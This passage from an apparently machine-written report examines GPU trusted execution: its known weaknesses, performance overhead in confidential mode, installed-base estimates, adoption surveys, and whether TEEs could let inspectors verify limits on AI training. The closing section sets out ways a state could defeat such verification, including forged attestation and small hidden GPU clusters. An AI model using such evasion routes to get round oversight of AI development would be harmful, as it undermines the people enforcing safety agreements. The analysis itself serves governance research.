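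| Timing of memory transfers | Gu and colleagues | Probably, at some cost in speed |
| Plaintext completion signals from SEC2 | Gu and colleagues | Uncertain, since SEC2 on the H100 may lack the circuits |
| 1,042 readable GPU registers | Gu and colleagues | Unknown, since most have no public description |
| GPU report does not cover the driver | CENSUS | Yes, if the customer measures the driver on the processor's side |
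| No combined processor and GPU attestation on Google Cloud | CENSUS | Yes |
| Start-up firmware and TDX module that outsiders cannot rebuild | CENSUS | Yes, if Google and Intel publish what is needed |
| Memory open to a compromised DPU | Eclypsium | Yes, with the right settings |
| GPU report not tied to a virtual machine | Goodin | Probably, but this would not repair a broken processor TEE |
| Deterministic encryption of server memory | Chuang and colleagues | No, it needs new processors |

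Some evidence suggests that NVIDIA can fix weaknesses on the GPU side. Earlier drivers used the same key to sign memory-wiping commands and other commands to SEC2. Newer drivers use dedicated keys for wiping, and the change reached H100s that customers already owned. One of the new keys is still unused, and Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA plans to use it to protect the wipe commands.

Processor makers can also fix many of the flaws that software attacks on their TEEs exploit. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX that need firmware and microcode updates, which protect customers only after the provider installs them.

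Flaws in the signature check are more worrying because every other protection relies on genuine firmware. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that in February 2025 Google found an insecure step in how AMD processors check microcode signatures, which allowed malicious microcode to load under SEV-SNP. Manufacturers can usually fix such a flaw with an update, unless the faulty code is in read-only memory.

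Another weakness is in the hardware descriptions that the host gives a virtual machine at start-up. These can contain code that the virtual machine's kernel runs, so a hostile host could use them to access protected memory. According to the forum post, Google did not publish signed reference values, which customers would need to detect changes to these descriptions. Cloud providers can fix this in software by measuring the descriptions and publishing the expected values.

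Deterministic memory encryption, by contrast, is built into the processor's circuits. Intel's early SGX processors for personal computers used a stronger method, but it covered only a few hundred megabytes. Intel switched to deterministic encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. The stronger method has not scaled to that size without a serious loss of speed, a problem that designers of new processors still have to solve. Until they do, an operator can keep an H100's firmware fully up to date and still have a processor beside it that is vulnerable to an attack using a $1,000 device.

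## What performance measurements found

Confidential mode slows a GPU down, and operators weigh that loss when they decide whether to turn it on. A provider that needs 100 GPUs without confidential mode would need 125 if the mode reduced each GPU's output by a fifth, but only 102 or 103 if it reduced output by 2%. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) expect most operators to give up confidentiality if it halves their throughput, the amount of work done per second.

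Published performance losses on the H100 alone range from nothing to 88%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the GPU's workload and the software driving it.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on a B300 in this mode at 99.8% of the normal speed. This fits NVIDIA's design, which leaves data unencrypted in the GPU's on-package memory. The slowdowns occur when data or commands enter or leave the GPU.

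Moving data between the processor and the GPU is slow in confidential mode because the processor does its share of the encryption in software. NVIDIA's 2023 account, cited in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), put the speed at about 4 GB/s. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) later reported 3 GB/s on an H100. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reported 5.8 GB/s, also on an H100, against 55 GB/s in normal mode. Yin and Wang measured 10 GB/s on an H200 and 11 GB/s on a B300.

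The processor affects these results as much as the GPU does. Yang and colleagues fixed their processor's clock at 2.1 GHz to get stable results, which may explain their low figure. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s for the B200 in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, and don't explain the difference.

Launching work on the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode. A GPU runs many small programs called kernels, and the processor sends a command to start each one. Confidential mode protects these commands too. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that each launch took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. These delays add up because a language model may need hundreds of launches to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. In their test of a 9-billion-parameter model, about 185 launches added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5.

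Asad and Grunseid found that Blackwell's NVLink encryption also reduces speed. It cut bandwidth for direct copies between B200s by 11% to 18% and increased the time for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The forum reply that described the encryption as running at or near full speed therefore somewhat overstated its speed.

### Loading weights and returning text

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Loading it takes 35 seconds at 4 GB/s and under 3 seconds at 50 GB/s. If the medical company starts its model once and runs it for a month, the extra half minute hardly matters, because the weights stay on the GPU.

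A GPU sends back very little data when it returns text. One token for each of 128 users is about 512 bytes, which would take roughly a tenth of a microsecond to transfer even at 4 GB/s. The delay comes mainly from the fixed overhead of each transfer. Yin and Wang found that copying 32 bytes off a GPU took 40 microseconds in confidential mode and 17 in normal mode.

The loading delay becomes serious when a provider keeps switching models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, using one H100 that served three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters but held only one at a time. The researchers, from the University of Murcia and IBM Research, had public research funding. The GPU handled 45% to 70% more requests in normal mode, so confidential mode reduced throughput by about 31% to 41%. With a 40-second deadline, the GPU finished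 50% of requests on time in confidential mode and 70% in normal mode. Once a model was loaded, it ran equally fast in both modes.

The slowdown is larger when a model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, because its weights have to cross the encrypted link repeatedly. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. The software kept part of the model in the server's main memory and loaded it onto the GPU as needed. Throughput fell by up to 88.2%.

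### Models that fit on one Hopper GPU

Three teams measured language models that fit on a single H100 or H200:

- The earliest benchmark is from Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. Most of the team worked at Phala, which sells confidential AI and also employs Yin and Wang. The project had a grant from io.net, where one of the authors worked, and the IOG Foundation.
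- Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, worked at ETH Zurich with hardware from Intel.
- Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, work at Mozilla.

| Team | GPU | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3–7% |
| | H100 | Phi-3, 14 billion | 2–5% |
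| | H100 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion, compressed | None measurable |
| | H200 | The same three models | 1–9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, rented from Azure | Llama 2, 7 billion | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, rented from Google | Mistral, 7 billion | 15% |
| | H100, rented from Google | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 billion | 17% |

The Mozilla team published speed gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the speed in confidential mode, whereas the table uses normal speed as the base throughout.

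Most of these differences come from how much arithmetic the GPU does for each launch and transfer. If the GPU handles 64 requests together instead of one, it needs about the same number of launches but does far more arithmetic, so the fixed overhead is a smaller share of the total. Longer prompts and larger models have a similar effect. In the ETH Zurich test, the loss shrank from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and prompts grew. In the 2024 benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model usually lost more than the 14-billion one.

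The same benchmark's result for the 70-billion-parameter model is limited evidence that the slowdown is small. The H100 produced only about 2.5 tokens a second in either mode, so each step took long enough that almost any fixed delay would barely change the speed. A faster setup for the same model could show a larger loss.

In the Mozilla test, the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lost more than the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. This is consistent with the pattern because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per step than Mistral. On a B300, Yin and Wang also measured larger losses for two mixture-of-experts models (25% and 28%) than for two ordinary models (13% and 14%).

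Wang and colleagues also report that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. This increase is probably a poor measure of the delay from encrypting prompts. The researchers sent the Mistral model ten requests a second, but in a separate test the server completed at most about 1.5 a second. Requests probably spent most of the wait in a queue, which grows whenever throughput falls.

It is harder to explain why a 7-billion-parameter model lost 15% in the Mozilla test but at most 8% in the ETH Zurich test. The Mozilla team did not trace the source of the slowdown. One possible reason is that serving software has improved in ways that help only normal mode. Yin and Wang found an example on an H200 with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its newer scheduling method raised throughput by 10% in normal mode but not in confidential mode, so the loss grew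 from about 1% to 11%.

For small jobs, a GPU may not be the cheapest confidential option. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as an Intel processor with TDX when requests came one at a time, and the same at a batch size of about 128. The comparison warrants some caution because Intel supported the work and the calculation relies on cloud prices, which change.

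### What adapted software recovers on Blackwell

Trusted execution can slow Blackwell GPUs by a larger percentage than Hopper GPUs. Blackwell GPUs do the arithmetic faster, so the fixed overhead takes up more of each step. Yin and Wang report that the same vLLM setup lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential AI. They tested one server with eight B200s and Intel processors, using the same disks and GPUs in both modes. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B model on one GPU, the standard version of SGLang, another open-source serving program, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput.

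The main cause was a wait at the end of each step. In normal mode, the processor starts copying the new tokens back from the GPU and immediately begins preparing the next step. In confidential mode, the copying function does not return until the driver has finished with the bounce buffer, so the processor has to wait and the GPU runs out of work. GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%.

The fix is to give the copy to a separate worker thread on the processor, which waits while the main thread prepares the next step. Asad and Grunseid report that this cut the time per token from 8.7 milliseconds to 5.6, the same as in normal mode. With this and other patches, a compressed 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% of its throughput at most loads. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The throughput figures before and after the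 patches come from different models, and a larger model would lose less anyway, but the drop in time per token supports the claim that the worker-thread patch produced most of the improvement.

Yin and Wang tried a simpler fix on a B300. They changed one vLLM setting so that each step no longer overlapped with the next. In a test with 128 simultaneous requests, throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, which closed 57% of the gap to the 4,522 measured in normal mode.

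Yin and Wang also wrote a worker-thread patch of about 30 lines. With 512 requests, the patched software reached 92% of normal throughput, up from 83% without the patch. They describe this as closing 92% of the gap, but it closed about half. They ran most B300 tests only once before returning the borrowed machine, so small differences between their results mean little.

Several other changes help on existing hardware:

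- **Recording launches.** Software can store a fixed sequence of launches on the GPU as a "CUDA graph" and start them all with one command. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, this reduced the slowdown from 2.4 times to 1.04 times. Real serving programs usually break the sequence into pieces, so they save less.
- **Using ordinary memory.** In confidential mode, pinned memory can even be slower than ordinary memory. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured 4 to 11 GB/s with pinned memory on a B300 and 15 GB/s with ordinary memory. NVIDIA's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, now uses ordinary memory for some transfers.
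- **Measuring time differently.** Some programs time several versions of a kernel and pick the fastest. Confidential mode restricts the usual timers because they could reveal secrets, so the programs may pick badly. A patch uses a clock on the GPU instead.
- **Loading through several contexts.** vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model on a B300. Yin and Wang got this down to 8.4 seconds by spreading the transfer over eight CUDA contexts that they had prepared in advance. Both times are for confidential mode. Some of the gain came from replacing a slow loader, since an existing faster one took 36 seconds.
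- **Encrypting ahead of time.** Tan and colleagues built PipeLLM for models that keep moving data in and out of the GPU. It predicts which data the GPU will need and encrypts it early. Each message has to use the next value of a shared counter, so a wrong guess can spoil everything encrypted after it. PipeLLM can then reorder the transfers or send dummy ones to bring the counter into line. It kept losses below 19.6% on an H100, with no change to the hardware or the serving programs.

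Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential AI services, show that confidential mode slows a program much less if the program has these changes. On B300s, confidential mode increased the time between tokens by about 1% with TensorRT-LLM. With unadapted vLLM, the increase was about 30% under heavy load and over 100% with few users.

The researchers disagree about why vLLM is slow. Asad and Grunseid attribute nearly all of the loss in their test to launches. Yin and Wang traced theirs to 1,138 small copies, each of which set up new memory first and took 44 times as long as usual. Both may be right, because the tests used different models and one handled 8 requests at a time while the other handled 128. Either way, the slowdown comes from how the software uses the link, and the software's developers can change that.

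### NVIDIA's own test

In 2026, NVIDIA tested Blackwell with the adapted software, running the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on an HGX B300 server with a patched version of SGLang. It advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but in its detailed results the GPU lost between 2.0% and 7.5% of its throughput with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens, or about 5% on average over seven load levels. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it lost between 1.0% and 3.6%.

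These figures are plausible because Asad and Grunseid got similar ones on the B200. However, NVIDIA sells the GPUs and chose a very large model, which suits confidential mode. NVIDIA also says it measured time to first token, but its results table leaves this out.

The medical company's summaries would probably fall at the better end of the range, because turning a long record into a short summary takes a lot of arithmetic but few steps. This assumes the model runs on one GPU, as in the example. If it were spread over several GPUs, short answers could have the higher overhead.

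### Models spread over several GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s. The median performance loss was about 3% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, and 14% with answers of 256 tokens. The GPUs exchange a large amount of data while they process the prompt and much less for each token they generate, so a longer answer spreads the overhead of processing the prompt over more tokens.

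Using four B200s instead of eight also reduced the loss, to 1.5%, and the model still delivered 94% of the throughput it had on eight. Operators can make that change without any update.

The remaining loss seems to be only partly a hardware limit. Asad and Grunseid call it a hardware floor because the GPUs have to encrypt the traffic, but encryption can't explain most of the delay that Verma and Drean measured in small exchanges between GPUs. In confidential mode, each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell, but also 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, where NVLink traffic is unencrypted. Verma and Drean suspect bookkeeping in NVIDIA's firmware, which NVIDIA might be able to speed up with an update.

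Training moves more data between GPUs than running a finished model does. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps on eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer with a standard 16-bit number format, and 24% longer with an 8-bit format. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18% to 21% for full fine-tuning on eight H200s or B300s. Losses were 30% to 32% for LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights and so does less arithmetic in each step.

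Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, measured the slowdown when software encrypts this traffic without dedicated circuits. NVIDIA had not released a driver for confidential training on several GPUs, so they wrote encryption programs that ran on the GPUs' own cores. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.7 times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long for the language model GPT-2 XL. Combining many small exchanges into fewer large ones reduced this to three times as long.

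This was an emulation, so the numbers don't measure the performance of any NVIDIA product. NVIDIA's 2023 design for Hopper would have used the copy engines' encryption circuits and might have been faster. Even so, the contrast with Blackwell's 11% to 13% suggests that a software update could not give older GPUs encrypted links at a speed most operators would accept.

### What still needs new hardware

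| Source of the loss | What software can do on existing GPUs | What needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Launching kernels | Record launches and replay them together | Little |
| Waiting for tokens to return | Use a worker thread or turn off overlapping | Little |
| Loading or swapping weights | Use several contexts, encrypt early, keep weights on the GPU | Full transfer speed, through TEE-I/O |
| NVLink traffic on Blackwell | Use fewer GPUs per model; perhaps faster firmware | Faster encryption circuits |
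| NVLink traffic on Hopper | Encrypt it slowly, or leave it unencrypted | Encryption circuits for the links |
| Traffic between servers | Send it through the processor | Direct transfers, through TEE-I/O in the GPU and the network card |

The largest of these remaining losses is in traffic between servers. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU and a network card, so data has to pass through the processor. Chrapek and colleagues cite 3 GB/s for this traffic on confidential GPU servers, against 40 GB/s on ordinary ones. The slowdown hardly affects a model that fits in one server, but a large training job across many servers would depend on this traffic constantly.

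TEE-I/O should remove much of the transfer overhead, but none of these teams tested it on a GPU, so the size of the gain is still a prediction.

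## What deployments and surveys show about use

With adapted software, confidential mode often reduces throughput by only a few per cent, so speed alone would not stop most operators from using it. Published data allow a decent estimate of how many accelerators contain TEE hardware, but not of the smaller number in servers where the operator can turn the TEE on, or the still smaller number running with it on.

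### How many accelerators have the hardware

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates AI chip sales by model and quarter, using company revenue, reported prices and analysts' figures. The table adds up these quarterly estimates, which begin in 2022 for NVIDIA and Google and in 2024 for the other makers, and end between September and December 2025. Epoch expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

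| Chips | Sold (millions) | Capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) | TEE hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 4.31 | 4.31 | Yes |
| NVIDIA H800 and H20, for China | 1.61 | 0.34 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1.60 | 4.05 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B300 | 0.94 | 2.37 | Yes |
| NVIDIA A100 and A800 | 1.02 | 0.32 | Partial |
| Google TPUs from Trillium on | 2.34 | 2.29 | Used by Google, closed to renters |
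| Older Google TPUs | 3.32 | 0.82 | Probably partial at best |
| AMD Instinct, up to the MI350 series | 0.79 | 1.02 | Probably partial at best |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.40 | 1.14 | Unknown |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 | 0.71 | Unknown |
| Total | 19.6 | 17.4 | |

The table includes 8.46 million NVIDIA chips with a full TEE (4.31 + 1.61 + 1.60 + 0.94 million). They make up 43% of the chips in the table but 64% of the computing capacity, because Blackwell GPUs are much faster than most of the other chips. Adding the newer TPUs would raise these shares to 55% and 77%, though outside customers cannot yet check a TPU's protection.

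The Amazon row uses Epoch AI's revised estimate of about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and reduces the capacity in proportion. Epoch's quarterly table has about 2.5 million, but its *Changelog* records that Epoch cut the estimate in March 2026 after Amazon disclosed more about its volumes.

The NVIDIA figures are the most reliable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch's total for the same chips is 6.85 million, about 2% below Huang's, with more Hopper GPUs and about 15% fewer Blackwell GPUs. The totals agree partly because Epoch raised its price assumptions when its Hopper count came out above NVIDIA's. The error could be much larger for other makers. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals extend a factor of about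 1.5 above and below the median.

The table also omits the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which has a TEE, because Epoch AI treats sales of NVIDIA's lesser data-centre GPUs as zero. Epoch counts chips delivered, including some that are not yet in a data centre. It put total sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and guessed that about 16 million were operating.

More importantly, the numbers are over a year old. Epoch found that computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued through 2026, the world now has more than three times the capacity in the table, and almost all of the capacity NVIDIA added is in chips with TEE hardware.

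### How many are in servers where it can be turned on

Nobody has published this number, but it must be considerably smaller. Epoch found that the NVL72 rack was the "overwhelmingly popular" form of Blackwell, and NVIDIA does not list the Grace processors in those racks for confidential virtual machines. If three quarters of the 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs went into such racks, about 1.9 million can get at most the partial protection of Confidential Bare Metal, and at most 6.6 million of the 8.46 million GPUs could have had a full TEE.

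The real figure is lower still because many H100 servers, including NVIDIA's own DGX H100, have fourth-generation Intel Xeons without usable TDX. Epoch cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by NVIDIA brought in about a fifth of its data-centre revenue, which suggests that the DGX H100 was a sizeable product but not the main one. Dell, Supermicro and others built most of the remaining servers, using both Intel and AMD processors, and there are no public sales figures by processor model.

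The large cloud companies probably do better than the average owner, since some of them got special fourth-generation Xeons with TDX.

### How many run with it on

There is no estimate of how many GPUs run with trusted execution enabled. Google, Apple and NVIDIA announced the deployments described below without saying how many GPUs they involve. NVIDIA could probably make the best estimate, because both of its verifiers contact the company. A count based on those contacts would miss customers who skip attestation, and it would count GPUs that attest repeatedly more than once unless NVIDIA removed the duplicates.

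Cloud companies' rental offerings are the next best evidence, though they show only where customers can get a confidential GPU, not how many do.

| Service | GPU and processor | Dates | Location | Existing or new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCC H100 v5 | One H100, AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | Preview November 2023, general availability September 2024 | East US 2 and West Europe at launch | Not stated |
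| Google A3 High | One H100, Intel Xeon with TDX | Preview April 2025, general availability July 2025 | One zone each in the Netherlands, Iowa and Ohio | Probably existing |
| Google G4 | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, AMD EPYC with SEV | Preview June 2026, general availability August 2026 | 36 zones in 19 regions | Very probably existing |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute at Google | Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors with TDX | Announced June 2026 | Undisclosed | Not stated |

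### Confidential GPUs at Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft was first, opening a preview with the H100 that it announced in *Preview* (2023). It made the machines generally available seven months after NVIDIA's general release. Hande (2024), in *General Availability*, recommends them for running, fine-tuning or training small to medium-sized models such as Llama 2. That suits the hardware, because Microsoft lists only one size, with a single H100. Microsoft does not explain whether it bought new servers or converted existing ones.

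Google followed ten months later with what Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* describes as its first confidential GPUs. They are in the A3 machine series, which Google also rents for ordinary work, so it probably turned on TEEs in servers it already had, or at least in servers of an existing design. Google offered the confidential GPUs in only three zones, each a separate part of a cloud region. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists some restrictions. Customers have to create a new virtual machine, because Google cannot convert one that is already running. They cannot reserve these H100s in advance or combine several machines into a cluster. They also cannot attach a TPU to any confidential virtual machine, so for now they cannot rent a confidential TPU.

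The G4 machines are available much more widely. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, write that Google offers the confidential version in every region where it has the standard one, including as cheap interruptible capacity. Google is unlikely to have installed separate servers in 19 regions for a preview, so it very probably uses one fleet and lets each customer choose whether to use the confidential version. That makes the G4 the best public example of an operator turning on TEEs across GPUs already in place. According to Google's release notes, the confidential G4 went from preview to general availability in less than two months, compared with three for the H100.

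However, the G4's processor gives weaker protection. Google lists it with AMD SEV, the original version of AMD's technology, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory. Only the later SEV-SNP also protects that memory against tampering by the hypervisor, and NVIDIA's deployment guides call for SEV-SNP. In its operating system labels, Google likewise mentions isolation and attestation for SEV-SNP and TDX but not for plain SEV. A company with medical records would therefore find confidential G4 machines in many more places than confidential H100s, but it would have to place more trust in Google's hypervisor.

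Each Azure and Google machine in the table has one GPU, although by January 2026 NVIDIA supported up to eight B200s in one confidential virtual machine. A customer whose model is too big for one GPU therefore needs a machine from another source.

### Apple's use of NVIDIA GPUs at Google

Apple's Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips until June 2026, when the company extended it to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the extension as intended for the company's most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and AI agents that use tools. The servers combine Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and Google's Titan security chip (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

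Apple did not treat the TEEs as sufficient. It added several protections, and some of them answer the physical attacks that researchers had published the previous autumn:

- Apple keeps a ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service, to which it can add entries but not change old ones. This makes it harder to slip in an outside machine with a forged report.
- For components that could leak user data if somebody compromised them, attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would still have to defeat the other one.
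- Apple counts the firmware and the host's operating system as software it has to trust, and opens them to inspection. A TEE is meant to make that unnecessary.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, away from anything a user sends.

Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them.

NVIDIA presents the service as large-scale adoption of its technology. It may well be the largest deployment of confidential GPUs so far, given how many people own Apple devices, but InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies disclosed neither the capacity nor the Google regions involved. Apple also kept its own servers running.

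The announcement is weak evidence about retrofitting. None of the three companies says whether Google already owned the servers. Apple's servers have Intel processors, while the only Blackwell machine that Google rents out as confidential has an AMD processor. Apple's fleet also has its own hardware ledger, which makes it more likely that the servers were set aside or bought for the purpose.

### Smaller providers on Blackwell

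Some smaller companies build on Google's machines. Lugani and Narjala quote the chief executive of Vertebrae, whose product processes workplace discussions, on choosing the confidential G4. They also quote a manager at Super Protocol, which runs confidential AI across several clouds and customers' own servers. These quotations are advertising, but they name real users. The hardware in these cases is Google's, so it very probably already existed.

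Others run Blackwell GPUs themselves, probably including Tinfoil and Confidential.ai, whose staff wrote two of the Blackwell benchmarks. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists Tinfoil, Apple, Google and WhatsApp among the companies whose designs are already in production. However, benchmarks on a B300 or B200 do not prove that paying customers use the same GPU, or show whether the servers previously ran in ordinary mode.

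### What the surveys measured

The most-quoted figure on adoption is that 75% of organisations use confidential computing. It comes from a July 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC, reported in *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025). The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members sell the technology, sponsored the paper.

IDC questioned 600 people, all managers or above, at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees in seven countries. A hundred each worked in finance, healthcare and government. IDC gave them a definition of confidential computing and asked which option best represented "your organization's adoption stage of this technology". The answers were:

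- 18.3% had deployed it in production.
- 56.7% were piloting or testing it.
- 18.7% planned to deploy it within 24 months.
- 6.3% had no active plans.

The 75% combines organisations that use confidential computing in production with those that are piloting it. Bues describes these organisations as "already using" the technology, while Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* describes them as "adopting" it. Elsewhere, Bues applies the 75% to organisations that are piloting or planning. They also add up to about 75%, by coincidence, but are a different group. Only the 18% in production are clearly using it for real work.

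Even that 18% cannot be converted into a number of accelerators. IDC's definition covers any hardware TEE, and Bues explains the technology in terms of the processor and its memory. IDC also counted organisations, not machines, so a bank with one confidential virtual machine and no GPU would answer "production", as would a bank with a thousand confidential GPUs. The limit of 10,000 employees also excludes the cloud companies and large AI developers that own most accelerators.

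The sample also leans towards likely users, since every respondent helped specify or build systems that handle confidential or regulated data each week. Of the 300 respondents outside finance, healthcare and government, 8% reported production use, compared with 37% in finance and 29% in healthcare.

Some of the survey results are hard to take at face value. In the same group of 300, 24% said they were not very or not at all familiar with confidential computing, but only 10% had no plans to use it. At least 14% must therefore have reported a deployment, a pilot or a plan despite being unfamiliar with the technology. Bues also gives two figures for what seems to be the same result. The share of respondents who call protection from outside attackers a top priority is 56% in the main text and 68% in the appendix.

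The survey is more useful on what holds adopters back. Checking the chain of attestation was a challenge for 84.5% of respondents, and 74.7% lacked skilled staff. Only 21.3% mentioned slower computing. These results fit the benchmarks and the trouble CENSUS had with attestation on Google Cloud. They suggest that better attestation software would do more for adoption than faster encryption, at least among organisations like those surveyed.

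Interest in AI was modest. Only 12% called the general security of AI systems a top priority, and 36% said the same about the data used to train models.

A forecast that the Linux Foundation (2021) and the Consortium published in October 2021 is also still cited. In it, the consultancy Everest Group predicted that revenue across the whole confidential computing market would grow by 90% to 95% a year and reach $54 billion in 2026. The forecast was made a year before the first GPU with a TEE went on sale, and it does not measure current use of confidential accelerators.

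### Whether installed chips could help oversee AI

The size of the installed base also matters because some researchers want companies or states to agree on limits to dangerous AI development, and any such agreement needs a way to check compliance. If a chip can prove to a customer what it is running, it might prove the same to an inspector.

Gloria Z makes the case for using commercial TEEs this way. The post came out of a fellowship on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, and does not necessarily represent the institute's view. An inspection might go like this:

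1. A company shows the inspector the source code of the software that runs its models. The code includes safety filters, access controls and a log of the computing resources each job uses.
2. The inspector reviews the code, builds it independently and records the fingerprint of the result.
3. The inspector requests fresh attestation reports from the company's servers and compares the fingerprints.
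4. The software regularly adds summaries of its work to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the inspector compares the log with what the company has declared.

The inspector would learn that every request passed through the filters, but would not read any user's messages. Gloria Z argues that oversight therefore does not require giving up privacy. The method resembles the check a phone makes on one of Apple's servers, so companies have a commercial reason to build most of it. Cryptographic proofs can also show that a particular model produced an answer, but they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

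By late 2025, NVIDIA had sold 8.46 million GPUs with the necessary device keys and attestation circuits. These GPUs made up nearly two thirds of the computing capacity in Epoch's table, and an agreement reached next year could begin with them.

However, Gloria Z notes that much of the literature on verifying AI stresses how long new hardware takes to arrive, though it regards hardware as the more robust basis. The delay is a reason to start with existing chips only if they are good enough, and there are strong grounds for thinking a treaty would need new ones. A treaty inspector has to worry about a state that controls the building, can open every server, and may have influence over the chip's manufacturer, which is a far stronger opponent than the dishonest employee a cloud customer worries about. Such a state could easily obtain the $1,000 device that defeated Intel's and AMD's memory encryption,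 and only new processors can fix that weakness. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could also forge reports for chips that do not exist. Gloria Z considers this reliance on a few vendors the hardest flaw to accept, and suggests open chip designs and keys derived from each chip's physical irregularities, both of which also require new chips.

The inspector also has difficulty knowing whether the company has presented all its servers, because attestation doesn't cover work done elsewhere. Gloria Z gives an example with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second. If the owner hides 1% of them, the hidden 100 GPUs perform 10^17 operations a second. In 10^7 seconds, or just under four months, they reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit on training in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Confidential mode makes such hidden work slightly harder to detect, because NVIDIA disables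 the performance counters that could show how busy a GPU has been.

The wait for new hardware depends on growth in computing capacity as well as on design time. At 3.3-fold growth a year, chips bought in the past year make up about 70% of all capacity, and the chips in use today would make up only about 9% after two years. New designs could therefore account for most of the world's computing capacity fairly quickly once makers shipped them. But 9% of the capacity is still millions of chips, and a state needs only 100 to break the strict limit. Rapid turnover therefore helps inspectors monitor the largest training runs but does very little to help them rule out a small hidden one.

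Grace Blackwell racks, where most of the newer GPUs in Epoch's count went, pose a further problem because Confidential Bare Metal trusts the customer's own administrators. An inspector needs protection against those administrators, since the customer is the party under inspection.

An agreement that asks companies to show that their declared services run approved safeguards could therefore start with chips already installed in servers whose processors support trusted execution. A treaty between hostile states could not rely on those chips, and new chips alone would not be enough. Gloria Z proposes that inspectors also measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, rerun randomly chosen jobs, and set timed challenges that a GPU can answer only if the declared model is in its memory. Even with these measures, Gloria Z considers finding undeclared computing a problem with no settled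 design.
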